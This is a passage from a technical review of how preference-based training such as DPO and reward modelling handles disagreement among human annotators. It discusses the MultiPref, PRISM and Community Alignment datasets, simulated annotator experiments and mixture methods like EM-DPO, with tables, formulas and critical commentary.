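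Zhang, Wang and colleagues also read samples of pairs on which annotators disagreed and recorded what seemed to have caused each disagreement. Many pairs had several apparent causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Apparent cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous prompt | 20% | 22% |
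| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Safety of the request | 16% | 0% |
| Answering or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Claimed inability to do the task | 4% | 4% |

One prompt asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and the annotators disagreed about whether a 356-word answer or a 53-word one was better. Another prompt told the model to pretend to be a database server. One response described such a server and the other started acting as one, each following a reasonable interpretation of the prompt.

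Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual taste rather than mistakes. The table only partly supports this. The researchers inferred the causes of disagreement from the texts, and they agreed only moderately on them (a kappa of just under 0.6, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The frequencies also cover only pairs on which annotators disagreed. Responses may differ in length just as often when annotators agree. If so, length would explain less of the disagreement than the table suggests.

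Later studies add other sources of disagreement. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (2026) attributes disagreement among experts to their different professional frameworks, not to their demographics. It also cites DICES, a dataset of safety ratings in which demographic factors did predict disagreement. *Whose Gold?* (2026) reports large disagreements between pools of annotators on individual items that small leaderboards do not show. Disagreement also depends on how closely matched the responses are. In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), people agreed more on prompts where AI raters saw a clear difference between the two responses.

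### Asking the same person twice

Few studies have people answer the same question twice. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports one that did, in which people compared two answers to queries from their own ChatGPT history, only one of which drew on stored personal information. Three days later, ten participants repeated a total of 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response 68% of the time overall, 74% when their original preference was strong and 59% when it was slight.

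An annotator who picks their favourite 80% of the time, independently on each occasion, would also repeat their choice 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). Four such annotators with the same favourite would split on 59% of pairs, more than in either of the datasets above. Ten people are too few for a precise estimate, and some of the mismatches may be changes to "about the same" rather than reversals. Each participant also judged answers to their own queries, so the study does not measure how often different people disagree about the same pair. The previous section's formula for persistent disagreement requires that rate as well as the rate at which one person repeats a choice.

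Ghafouri and colleagues looked for accidental repeats in existing data. In PRISM, a dataset of rated conversations described below, they found 683 cases where the same person had rated nearly identical exchanges, and the two ratings differed by at least 15 points in 20% of them. They also used PluriHarms, in which 100 annotators rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. It has three pairs of prompts with the same meaning but different wording, and an annotator's two ratings differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases. One annotator rated a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

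In 44 of the inconsistent PRISM cases, the two exchanges were identical. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that 25 of these showed non-attitudes, 14 showed preferences made up on the spot, four showed confusion about the task, and one showed a genuine but unsettled preference. Because they selected these cases for their inconsistency, the proportions do not show how common non-attitudes are among all ratings. Ratings can also change when preferences have not, since someone who scores everything more generously on one day may still rank the responses in the same order.

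### People, places and prompts in PRISM

Random inconsistency should average out over a large group, so differences between groups are better evidence of persistent disagreement. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models in late 2023. Participants wrote their own opening messages. In some conversations they could discuss anything, while in others the researchers asked them to choose a topic that reflected their values or was controversial in their community. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a sliding scale.

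The models' rankings changed with the type of conversation and the participants' location. Zephyr-7B did well on controversial topics but not in open conversations, and Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern. Compared with the overall ranking, one Llama model fell seven places among participants in Asia, and Mistral-7B rose seven places in Africa. Rankings based on random samples of 100 people were unstable. In the US sample, even the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being a participant's top choice. These models are now obsolete, so how much the rankings varied matters more than where each model placed.

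Kirk and colleagues found that features such as length, formatting and refusals explained only 6% of the variation in scores. They left to future work the question of how much variation comes from the person, the prompt or the type of conversation. This is difficult to calculate because participants wrote their own prompts and so mostly judged different responses. A regional difference may partly reflect what people in that region asked about. Some prompts did overlap, and seven religious and seven irreligious participants all asked whether God exists. Kirk and colleagues report that people's preferences still differed when the prompts matched, but a single conversation per person cannot show whether such differences would last. Others have since trained models on PRISM, including Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026) in *MixDPO*, and a later section covers the results.

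### Community Alignment and the responses nobody saw

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, gave everyone the same options. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and chose among four model-generated responses to each. The researchers selected three of the responses by hand, two to express opposite values and one to be balanced, and the fourth was a model's default answer. For most prompts, the values came from two scales used to compare cultures, one running from traditional and religious to secular and the other from economic and physical security to self-expression.

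In every country, people's average scores clustered around the balanced position, but a substantial share fell into each of the four combinations of values, so nationality is a poor guide to an annotator's type. Because the scores form a single cluster, they look more like a continuum than two opposing camps. Part of the spread is probably due to chance, since each person's scores rest on only about 14 prompts across the two scales, and someone who chose at random would also fall into one of the four combinations.

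The responses of 21 language models were much more alike. In English, nearly all of them leaned towards secular and self-expressive values, a range that covered only 41% of people's scores. When a model produced four responses to a prompt in the usual way, at least one was traditional only 15% of the time. Annotators cannot show that they disagree about religion if every response they see is secular, so an ordinary dataset may understate how much people differ.

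Asking one model for four responses "that represent diverse values" raised the share of sets with a traditional option to 60%. Zhang, Milli and colleagues tested whether this variety helped training. A model labelled responses to PRISM's prompts according to one chosen value at a time, and the researchers fine-tuned models on those labels with several methods, including DPO. Models trained on ordinary responses expressed the chosen value more strongly than the originals only about half the time, which is no better than chance. Models trained on the varied responses did so about 70 to 90% of the time. The experiment shows that varied responses make a preference learnable, but it doesn't show how DPO resolves a conflict, because the labels were simulated and all favoured the same value.

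The researchers then used this approach to build the Community Alignment dataset. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries, and at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts. The median annotator made 67 comparisons, compared with 19 in PRISM. Annotators chose one response out of four, and the dataset records who made each choice. Both features help to identify hidden types, as discussed in the previous section.

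### Is disagreement an error to remove?

Many developers treat a split vote as a sign of bad data. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) turns this view into a statistical method. The method assumes that every comparison has a hidden true label: the first response, the second, or a tie. It alternates between estimating the true labels from the votes and estimating how often each annotator gives the true label. An annotator's reliability is their average accuracy over the three possible labels.

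The method then reduces the influence of contested pairs on the DPO loss. If $P$ is the share of the vote for one response, counting reliable annotators more, the weight of a pair is

$$\tfrac12\Big(1+\tanh\frac{1-H(P)}{\lambda}\Big)$$

where $H$ is the entropy in bits, which is 0 for a unanimous vote and 1 for an even split, and λ is a setting. With equally reliable annotators and λ = 1, a unanimous pair has a weight of 0.88 and a 3–2 split has a weight of 0.51. No pair's weight falls below one half, but the method removes pairs whose estimated true label is a tie. Huang and colleagues report better results on alignment benchmarks than with standard methods.

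This approach makes sense if dissenters are careless, but it fails if they have a different preference. In the earlier example with two camps, 70% of annotators always choose the formal reply and 30% always choose the casual one. The method would take the majority's choice as the true label, so an annotator in the minority would have an accuracy of zero on these pairs, while someone who answered at random would be right half the time. The method would therefore rate minority annotators as less reliable than random guessers, even though they never contradict themselves. Huang and colleagues say the hidden label is a statistical summary and is not meant to impose one correct answer, but it still determines which response the policy learns to prefer.

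Measuring reliability by self-consistency would avoid this mistake, but it is not neutral either. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of annotators gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average than the less consistent half. Part of this difference may be an artefact, since someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Either way, a filter meant to remove noise would also have removed many of the people with more permissive views. Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing the less consistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

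Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Hidden Consensus* that a forced choice can make people seem to disagree when several answers are valid. One of their examples is the year of Malaysia's independence. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, but Malaysia formed in 1963, so either year can be a reasonable answer. They asked 20 Malaysians to judge responses to 107 prompts. Each prompt had three responses, and three people marked each response as acceptable or not. On 79% of prompts, at least two responses were each acceptable to two or more judges.

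That percentage is less informative than it looks, because participants accepted 65% of all responses, and accepting that share at random would have met the same standard for about 80% of prompts. The result still shows that people often accept more than one answer, which a forced choice conceals. Chua and colleagues suggest that the accepted answers reflect shared cultural perspectives, but the result does not establish this, although participants' written reasons give some examples.

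Asking annotators the same question more than once could settle part of this dispute by separating careless mistakes from stable differences in values. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* defends disagreement as an expression of human diversity, but accepts that it is still hard to tell apart from error in practice. Repetition would not settle every case, because annotators may answer consistently while interpreting the question differently. For example, one may take "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that a developer should then fix the instructions before trying to personalise the model.

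### From disagreement to a trained model

Records of people's choices can show that people differ, but not what a policy would learn from them. One way to find out is to calculate it, as Shirali and colleagues did with the Pew surveys described earlier. They found that sampling the alternatives differently could change the Borda ranking for one question in five.

The model uses the share of a group that chose each survey answer to predict how its members would choose between any two answers. If 40% of a political group chose one answer and 20% chose another, the model predicts that its members would pick the first 67% of the time. One question asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. "Not too likely" had the highest Borda score when all alternatives were sampled equally often, although it was only the second or third choice among Republicans,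 Democrats and people with no party leaning. "Not at all likely", the first choice among Republicans, had the highest average reward. Moving 20% of the sampling probability between alternatives was enough to change the Borda winner.

Shirali and colleagues chose this question to illustrate the problem. They report that the Borda and average-reward rankings agreed on most questions, possibly because the political groups often gave similar answers. The question also concerns people's next car rather than a choice between two chatbot replies, and the researchers did not train a policy on the surveys.

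Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry reward models, not DPO policies, on real disagreements in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, then tested them on held-out pairs. In theory, these models should give an evenly split pair a reward gap of zero, and divided pairs smaller gaps than pairs on which annotators agreed. But in comparisons between a strongly divided pair and one on which annotators agreed, the divided pair had the smaller gap only 44% to 49% of the time, slightly less often than chance. This was true whether the researchers trained on every annotator's label or only on the majority's.

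The theoretical result assumes unlimited labels for each pair, whereas these models had to predict the rewards of new pairs from their text. They may have learned that annotators usually prefer, for example, more detailed answers, and applied this even to pairs on which annotators disagreed. The text contains some clues to disagreement. A model that predicted both the mean and the variance of each response's reward gave the right order in 62% of comparisons on MultiPref and 58% on HelpSteer2, and it predicted individual preferences about as well as the ordinary models.

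Replacing human annotators with a language model judge does not solve the problem of disagreement. The judge that Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested picked a winner for 74% of the MultiPref pairs on which annotators disagreed and 73% of those on which they agreed. When people disagreed about whether a model should comply with a request or refuse it, the judge chose compliance 68% of the time and refusal 18%. A developer who trains DPO on such verdicts gets a dataset that records the judge's choices but not the disagreement among people.

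## Controlled experiments: training on annotators with known, conflicting preferences

Nobody knows the true reward functions of the annotators who labeled a human preference dataset, so a developer cannot check how closely a trained model matches each of them. With simulated annotators, a researcher can check this by writing a reward function for each type of annotator, generating labels from it, training a model on the pooled labels, and comparing the result with the original reward functions.

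### From one annotator to two

*A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues, 2023) starts with a single annotator who has a preference distribution $p^*$ over outcomes and chooses A over B with probability $p^*(A)/(p^*(A)+p^*(B))$. This is the Bradley-Terry model with a reward of $\log p^*$, so a reward model trained on enough comparisons should recover the whole distribution. In the paper's test, the outcomes were numbers from −10 to 10, and the annotator's distribution had a narrow peak at −2.5 with 40% of the probability and a broader one at 2.5 with the other 60%. A small neural network trained on 32,768 random comparisons reproduced both peaks.

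For the same annotator, the earlier formula for DPO's optimum becomes

$$\pi(x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\,p^*(x)^{1/\beta}$$

Dumoulin and colleagues trained DPO with β at 1, 4 and 16, and the policies matched this formula.

They then assigned each peak to a different annotator and treated the outcomes as coffee temperatures. One annotator likes iced coffee (−2.5) and supplies 40% of the labels, and the other likes hot coffee (2.5) and supplies 60%. The dataset does not record who made each choice. The peaks and their weights are the same as before, but the labels are very different. The table shows how often lukewarm coffee (0) wins in each case, calculated from the two distributions.

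| Comparison | One annotator who likes both | Two annotators, pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Lukewarm over iced | 1.6% | 60% |
| Lukewarm over hot | 4% | 43% |

Someone who likes both iced and hot coffee almost never picks lukewarm. In the pooled data, however, the iced-coffee drinker picks lukewarm over hot, and the hot-coffee drinker picks it over iced. The model trained on these labels produced lukewarm coffee, which neither annotator likes, instead of iced or hot.

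The loss in this experiment equals the DPO loss with β = 1 and a uniform reference policy, so the result applies to DPO at that setting. A smaller β would change the result. At β = 0.1, the exact optimum concentrates around the temperature with the highest Borda score, about 1.3. That temperature suits the hot-coffee drinker fairly well but does not suit the other annotator at all.

Dumoulin and colleagues repeated the experiment with sentences. They trained one language model on sentences of up to 20 tokens and another on sentences of 30 to 50 tokens, and used their probabilities as the preferences of two annotators. A third model, trained on sentences of all lengths below 50 tokens, generated the pairs and then learned from the labels. When each label came from one of the two annotators at random, the third model wrote medium-length sentences much more often than either annotator's model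 did. When all the labels came from a single annotator whose distribution was an equal blend of the two annotators' distributions, it learned to write both short and long sentences.

The sentence experiment used log probabilities divided by sentence length. Every extra token lowers the probability of a sentence, so with raw probabilities even the annotator who favours long sentences would choose a short one over a long one 97% of the time. Dividing by length reduced this to 5%. It also makes the loss different from DPO's, although the model still trains directly on preferences.

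A model with two components recovered both coffee drinkers' distributions without knowing who made each choice. The same approach failed on the sentences.

### Forty responses on a circle

Shirali and colleagues applied DPO itself to a simulated conflict between three equally common types of annotator. The 40 prompts and 40 responses are each numbered around a circle. One type's favourite response is 10 places before the prompt's number, another's has the same number as the prompt, and the third's is 10 places after it. Each type's reward falls linearly with distance from its favourite until it reaches zero. Rewards depend only on the offset between response and prompt, so a single curve over offsets describes each policy. The reference policy is uniform and β is 1.

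The policy trained on the average reward favoured offsets around −10 and 10, while DPO favoured offsets near 0. The DPO policy largely followed the Borda score, as the theory predicts.

This outcome depends on how the researchers designed the middle type. If all three reward curves had the same shape, an offset of 0 would have at least as high an average reward as −10 or 10, because it has another type on each side. The experiment confirms that a trained DPO policy makes the predicted error when the rewards are arranged to produce it, but it doesn't measure how often real preferences have this arrangement.

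Both losses from the earlier section on hidden types helped. Shirali and colleagues multiplied the variance correction by a strength α, which is 0 for ordinary DPO and 1 in the derivation. At α = 1 the policy already favoured −10 and 10, and larger values brought it closer to the average-reward policy. A developer could not tune α this way on real data, where the average-reward policy is unknown. The consensus loss had fewer usable records, because it learns only from those on which all types agree, but it also came close to the average-reward policy.

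Calling DPO's policy an error assumes that the average reward is the right target. If the aim were instead to produce responses that a random annotator prefers to a random alternative, offsets near 0 would be correct and the two new losses would have made the policy worse.

### Length preferences in Llama-3-8B

Shirali and colleagues then used a real language model, Llama-3-8B. They took prompts and response pairs from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, discarded the human labels, and simulated three types of annotator who care only about the combined length of the prompt and response. One type prefers long texts, one short and one medium. For the pooled dataset, a randomly chosen type labelled each of 160,800 pairs. They fine-tuned the model for one pass through the data with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters.

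The test was whether the trained model ranked each of 17,104 new pairs in the same order as the average reward. Guessing would score 50%. The table gives the mean over five runs, with the lowest and highest in brackets.

| Model | Pooled labels, ordinary loss | Consensus labels and loss |
|---|---|---|
| DPO policy | 67.4% (65.6–68.8) | 71.7% (66.6–75.2) |
| Reward model | 89.6% (85.4–92.3) | 93.9% (92.0–95.3) |

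The consensus loss improved scores by 4.3 points in both rows. But the DPO runs varied a lot, and the worst run with the consensus loss scored below three of the five ordinary runs.

The comparison also favours the consensus loss in two ways. First, the researchers drew new labels from all three types until they agreed, so every pair got a usable label. Real people would often repeat their answers, and pairs on which they firmly disagree might never produce a consensus. Second, consensus labels are less noisy. If the average margin is 1, a unanimous label favours the better response 95% of the time, compared with 73% for a single annotator with that margin. Some of the improvement may therefore come from less noise instead of a better target. Training on labels from one simulated annotator who holds the average reward would help to separate the two effects.

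Disagreements about length are also unusually simple. A model can measure length exactly, and the simulated annotators never misread a prompt or change their preferences. Real disagreements over tone or safety are probably harder to learn from text.

### Why DPO scored so far below the reward model

DPO scored 22 points below the reward model, a gap about five times as large as the gain from the consensus loss. The gap is the same size in both columns of the table, so pooling the labels is unlikely to explain it.

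One probable cause is the reference policy. Shirali and colleagues used a uniform one, which gives every response the same probability, so the implicit reward is β times the log probability of the response. As in the sentence experiment, this builds in a preference for short texts. If the policy gives each token a probability of one quarter and β = 0.1, adding ten tokens to a response lowers its implicit reward by 1.4, so the model predicts that annotators will choose the shorter version 80% of the time. With an ordinary reference policy, the same penalty appears in the log probabilities of both the policy and the reference policy, so it cancels at the start of training. Here, training had to overcome a strong initial preference for short responses on a task that was entirely about length.

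Fitting preferences is also harder in general for a DPO policy than for a reward model. A reward model can add one output that scores the whole text, while a DPO policy can change a response's score only by changing the probabilities of its tokens, many of which also appear in other responses. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* cites work from 2024 in which methods such as DPO often improved preference-ranking accuracy only modestly, and suggests that the reference model may be partly responsible.

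DPO can still learn what distinguishes one group from another when it trains on each group separately. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) trained a DPO model for each of several demographic groups, starting from four base models. The models chose their own group's most common answer 40.6% of the time, compared with 28.0% for models trained on other groups. The fit improved for every group, but the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups widened.

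The theorem that DPO and reward models produce the same ranking assumes unlimited data and an unrestricted policy. Both methods approach that ranking, but the Llama runs suggest that a DPO policy can finish training far from it. Results from reward models are therefore weak evidence about the size of an effect in DPO. The Llama test also scored only the ranking of existing pairs, and did not measure whether the trained policy wrote short, medium or long responses, which is what a user would notice.

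### How large the error from pooling is

Two other simulations help isolate the part of the error that comes from disagreement. Echenique and colleagues simulated people with different reward gaps between two options and fitted a Bradley-Terry model to their pooled choices. The error leveled off above zero as they added more choices. The same happened when the rewards depended on four features of each option, for all four distributions they tried of people's weights on those features. They gave the Bradley-Terry model the true choice sharpness, so the remaining error did not come from setting the sharpness wrongly.

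*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) used simulated personas calibrated to real users, called "digital twins". A standard reward model trained on their pooled choices ranked 12% of pairs differently from the population's average reward. The reward model in the Llama experiment had a similar rate, 10%, although the two set-ups have little in common.

They explain the source of the error when each person's reward is a weighted sum of features. If the feature differences between responses follow a normal distribution, the fitted weights are proportional to a weighted average of everyone's weights. People with more predictable choices count for less in that average, so someone with extremely strong preferences has almost no influence.

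Aouad and colleagues propose replacing the usual loss with one that counts only whether the model ranks each pair in the same order as the label. At the optimum, the model follows the majority on each pair as closely as it can. If people's rewards are spread symmetrically around the average, the majority always chooses the response with the higher average reward, so the ranking is correct. This method reduced the disagreement from 12% to 8% of pairs, even though nothing guaranteed that the simulated personas met the symmetry condition. It would not help in the earlier, lopsided 30/70 example, where the majority's choice has the lower average reward.

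These percentages depend heavily on which pairs the researchers test. The standard model's weights were 63 degrees from the true average weights. If feature differences were spread evenly in all directions, an angle that large would reverse the order of 35% of pairs. Only 12% were reversed, which implies that most of the test pairs differed in ways on which the two sets of weights agree.

### Helpfulness and harmlessness in one reward model

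Siththaranjan and colleagues studied conflicting labelling instructions instead of invented tastes, using the equal mix of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons in Anthropic's dataset. The conflict had little effect at first because most prompts in the harmlessness half were attempts to provoke bad behaviour, so a model could infer from the prompt which standard applied. To hide the standard, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the other standard. When GPT-3.5 used the original annotator's standard, it agreed with the human label 63% of the time, similar to the agreement between people on this dataset.

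Reward models based on Llama-2-7B were trained on each set of labels and tested in two ways. The first test used 187 pairs, each with a safe and an unsafe response to the same prompt, and counted how often the model scored the unsafe response higher. The second measured how often the model agreed with human judgments of helpfulness on ordinary prompts.

| Training labels | Unsafe response scored higher | Helpfulness accuracy |
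|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, pooled | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The pooled model fell between the other two on both tests. It kept about four fifths of the helpfulness model's advantage in accuracy and a little over half of the harmlessness model's advantage on the unsafe pairs. It probably kept more of the first advantage because the two standards seldom conflict on ordinary prompts. A model trained on harmlessness alone does no better than chance on those prompts, which suggests that the harmlessness labels add noise without systematically favouring the less helpful response. On the unsafe pairs, the two standards often favour different responses, so training on both sets of labels produces a compromise.

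These are scores from reward models, and the researchers did not train a policy on them. The models are also small and several generations old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current assistants.

### Distributional preference learning

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning to detect this kind of conflict without recording its source. A distributional model gives each response a range of possible values instead of the single number an ordinary reward model gives. The range should be wide when the value depends on who is judging or by what standard.

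In the first version, the network predicts a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$ for each response, and treats its value as a draw from a normal distribution. If an annotator chose response $a$ over response $b$, the loss is

$$-\log\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{s_a^2+s_b^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The expression inside the logarithm is the probability that a draw for $a$ exceeds a draw for $b$. With means 1 apart and standard deviations of 0.5, the model predicts that annotators choose $a$ 92% of the time. If the standard deviations rise to 2, the prediction falls to 64%.

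The second version does not assume a normal distribution. It divides the range of values into ten evenly spaced levels and predicts a probability $p_i$ for each level. The loss is

$$-\log\Big(\sum_{i>j}p_i(a)\,p_j(b)+\tfrac12\sum_i p_i(a)\,p_i(b)\Big)$$

so a draw in which both responses land on the same level counts as half a win.

Siththaranjan and colleagues first tried the method on simulated responses numbered from 0 to 1. Every annotator valued a response below 0.8 at its own number. From 0.8 upwards, half of the annotators valued a response at twice its number and the rest valued it at zero, so the average value still equalled the number. At 0.8, however, the Borda score drops from about 0.9 to 0.45. An ordinary reward model reproduced this drop, while the distributional models correctly predicted a wide range of values for the contested responses.

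To measure hidden conflict in a whole dataset, they calculate the share of the variation in value that the text of the response explains:

$$r^2=\frac{\mathrm{Var}[\mu]}{\mathrm{Var}[\mu]+\mathbb{E}[s^2]}$$

For the version with means and standard deviations, $r^2$ was 0.89 on the helpfulness labels, 0.77 on the harmlessness labels and 0.53 on the pooled labels. For the ten-level version, it was 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. In both versions, the lower value on the pooled labels reflects the conflict. But the two versions give very different values for the same labels, so $r^2$ is useful for comparing datasets under one version, not as an absolute measure of disagreement.

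A developer can also use the predicted range to score responses. Siththaranjan and colleagues ranked responses by the value that only 1% of draws would fall below, which penalises responses whose value is in dispute. With the ten-level version, the share of pairs in which the unsafe response scored higher fell from 32.1% to 13.4%, and helpfulness accuracy stayed at 66.2%. With the other version, that share fell from 30.5% to 20.3%, but helpfulness accuracy dropped by two points. Ranking responses by their means alone, both versions scored the unsafe response higher more often than the ordinary pooled model did.

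As an earlier section explained, pooled labels are not enough in general to determine how much annotators differ. Distributional preference learning estimates this by assuming that the values of two responses are independent draws. Under that assumption, a response that wins about half of its comparisons against both strong and weak rivals must have a wide range of values. The method can fail when the assumption is false. For the earlier population of two equal and opposite camps, the best fit gives every response the same mean and an $r^2$ of zero, just as it would if everyone were indifferent.

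The signal also seems weaker when the conflict comes from ordinary annotators rather than two sets of instructions, since the similar model in the previous section was only modestly better than chance at identifying divided pairs in MultiPref and HelpSteer2.

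## Training a mixture of preference types: the algorithms and their test results

Distributional preference learning can flag responses that people may disagree about, but it still trains a single model. A preference mixture has several policies or reward functions, with a weight for each. A developer who knew every annotator's type could simply run DPO separately on each type's records. But the types are usually unknown, and sorting the annotators requires a policy for each type, which the developer can't train until the annotators are sorted.

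### EM-DPO, step by step

Chidambaram and colleagues handle this circularity with expectation-maximization (EM), a standard statistical method for data with hidden groups. Their algorithm, EM-DPO, starts from a guess, then alternates between sorting the annotators and retraining the policies. It uses a record of which comparisons came from the same annotator, but no other information about that person.

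Training begins with K copies of the reference policy, one for each type. The weight $\eta_k$ is the estimated share of annotators who belong to type k, and it starts at 1/K. Each round of training has two steps.

The E-step calculates the probability $\gamma_{ik}$ that annotator $i$ belongs to type $k$:

$$\gamma_{ik}=\frac{\eta_k\prod_j P_k(c_{ij})}{\sum_{\ell}\eta_\ell\prod_j P_\ell(c_{ij})}$$

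Here $c_{ij}$ is the annotator's $j$-th choice, and $P_k(c_{ij})$ is the probability of that choice according to the implicit rewards of policy $k$. The product runs over all the choices this annotator made.

Suppose two types are equally common and an annotator has made three choices. The choices have probabilities 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 under type 1, and 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 under type 2. The products are 0.336 and 0.060, so the annotator belongs to type 1 with probability 0.336/0.396, or about 85%. If only a fifth of annotators were type 1, the same three choices would give a probability of 58%. A fourth choice with probability 0.3 under type 1 and 0.7 under type 2 would lower the original 85% to 71%.

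The M-step sets each type's weight to the average of $\gamma_{ik}$ over all annotators. It then trains every policy with DPO on all the records, multiplying the loss on each record by the probability that its annotator belongs to that policy's type. For the annotator in the example, this factor is 0.85 for the type 1 policy and 0.15 for the type 2 policy. The two steps then repeat, starting with an E-step that uses the retrained policies.

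The E-step formula has no term for the prompts because Chidambaram and colleagues assume that people's preferences are independent of the prompts they see, as in the earlier theorem on three-way choices. If the formula were applied to a chatbot's own users, it would leave out what their prompts reveal about their type.

The starting point also matters. If all K policies start as copies of the reference policy, their implicit rewards are zero, so each gives every choice a probability of one half. The E-step then assigns every annotator equally to all the types, the M-step trains every policy the same way, and the copies never separate. Chidambaram and colleagues avoid this by starting from groups found with K-means, a simple clustering algorithm. They acknowledge that EM is sensitive to the starting groups and can converge to a poor solution. A developer could check for this by training from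 several starting points, but each would require repeating the whole procedure.

### Opinions from four countries

To test the algorithm, Chidambaram and colleagues simulated annotators from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan using poll results from GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of international survey questions. Each annotator answered 32 questions by drawing from their country's results. For example, a Mexican annotator asked about using the army against drug traffickers supported it with probability 84%, opposed it with probability 13%, and otherwise gave no opinion. The drawn answer became the preferred response, and one of the other answers, picked at random, became the rejected one. The 1,500 training annotators supplied 48,000 comparisons, and the test used new wordings of the same questions.

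Training started from Mistral 7B and used a β of 0.1 and five rounds of EM. The table gives the share of test pairs on which the policy's implicit reward was higher for the chosen response than for the rejected one, with the average margin in brackets.

| Method | Britain | Indonesia | Mexico | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 0.681 (0.61) | 0.732 (1.14) | 0.754 (1.19) | 0.754 (1.19) |
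| K-means, then DPO on each group | 0.702 (0.75) | 0.718 (1.23) | 0.747 (1.31) | 0.765 (1.16) |
| EM-DPO | 0.710 (0.85) | 0.715 (1.47) | 0.747 (1.56) | 0.767 (1.62) |
| DPO with countries known | 0.703 (0.73) | 0.740 (1.30) | 0.738 (1.23) | 0.779 (1.18) |

The accuracies barely differ. EM-DPO is ahead of plain DPO for Britain and Pakistan and behind for Indonesia and Mexico, and its average over the four countries is less than half a point higher. If each accuracy was measured on the 256 evaluation examples listed in the paper's settings, its standard error is about 2.7 points, so most of these differences could be due to chance. Even when the countries are known during training, the average rises by only one point, which suggests that a mixture can't improve accuracy much on this dataset.

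The comparison also favours mixtures because the researchers scored each country using whichever policy in the mixture had the largest margin on that country's test data, while plain DPO had only one policy. Picking the best of several policies would probably raise the score even if they differed only by chance. The score measures whether the mixture contains a suitable policy for each country, but not whether the algorithm would match a new person to the right one.

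### Why a larger margin need not mean a better fit

EM-DPO clearly raises the reward margins, which Chidambaram and colleagues consider strong performance. EM-DPO also beats the policies trained with known countries. They take this as a sign that it finds further structure within each country.

However, a margin can grow only because the policy has become more confident. Suppose annotators choose response 1 over response 2 in 70% of comparisons. The best-fitting reward gap is 0.85, which predicts that rate. The margin is +0.85 on the 70% of records where response 1 won and −0.85 on the rest, so the average is 0.34. If further training raises the gap to 3, the average margin rises to 1.2 and the accuracy stays at 70%. But the policy then predicts that annotators will choose response 1 in 95% of comparisons, and its average loss is 0.95, compared with 0.61 for the best fit and 0.69 for a coin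 flip.

The four-country test results fit this pattern, with larger margins but not consistently higher accuracy. The repeated rounds of training may have widened the margins. The average DPO loss on unseen choices would be a better measure because it penalises overconfidence.

### Opposed personalities and three-way choices

Chidambaram and colleagues' other test was harder for plain DPO. They used 990 short phrases from a personality questionnaire, each scored on one of five traits, and invented three personalities. Personality 1 likes phrases that express openness or extraversion and dislikes those that express neuroticism. Personality 2 has the opposite tastes. Personality 3 likes phrases that express conscientiousness or agreeableness. The three personalities make up 30%, 30% and 40% of annotators, respectively.

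Every annotator made one choice, between either two phrases or three. As an earlier section explained, when camps of annotators have exactly opposite preferences, their two-way choices look like indifference, but three-way choices can reveal the camps. The table gives accuracies.

| Method | Personality 1 | Personality 2 | Personality 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 0.532 | 0.512 | 0.666 |
| EM-DPO, two-way choices | 0.515 | 0.550 | 0.651 |
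| EM-DPO, three-way choices | 0.584 | 0.584 | 0.634 |
| DPO with types known | 0.760 | 0.773 | 0.710 |

Plain DPO does little better than chance for the two opposed personalities, because their choices largely cancel out and the shared policy mostly learns the preferences of personality 3. EM-DPO with three-way choices raises accuracy to 58.4% for both opposed personalities, but lowers it from 66.6% to 63.4% for personality 3. Average accuracy, weighted by each personality's share, rises from 58.0% to 60.4%. With two-way choices, EM-DPO averages 58.0%, the same as plain DPO.

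The results agree with the theory, but the gain is modest. Training with known types reaches 74.4%, so EM-DPO recovers only about 15% of the possible improvement, and the model with known types also had a large dataset. Part of the gain may come from the format of the data rather than from identifying the types, because choosing one phrase out of three shows that it beat two others, which is more information than a two-way choice gives. The paper compares EM-DPO with only one plain DPO model, so it does not separate these two effects.

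### The number of types, and disagreement inside a type

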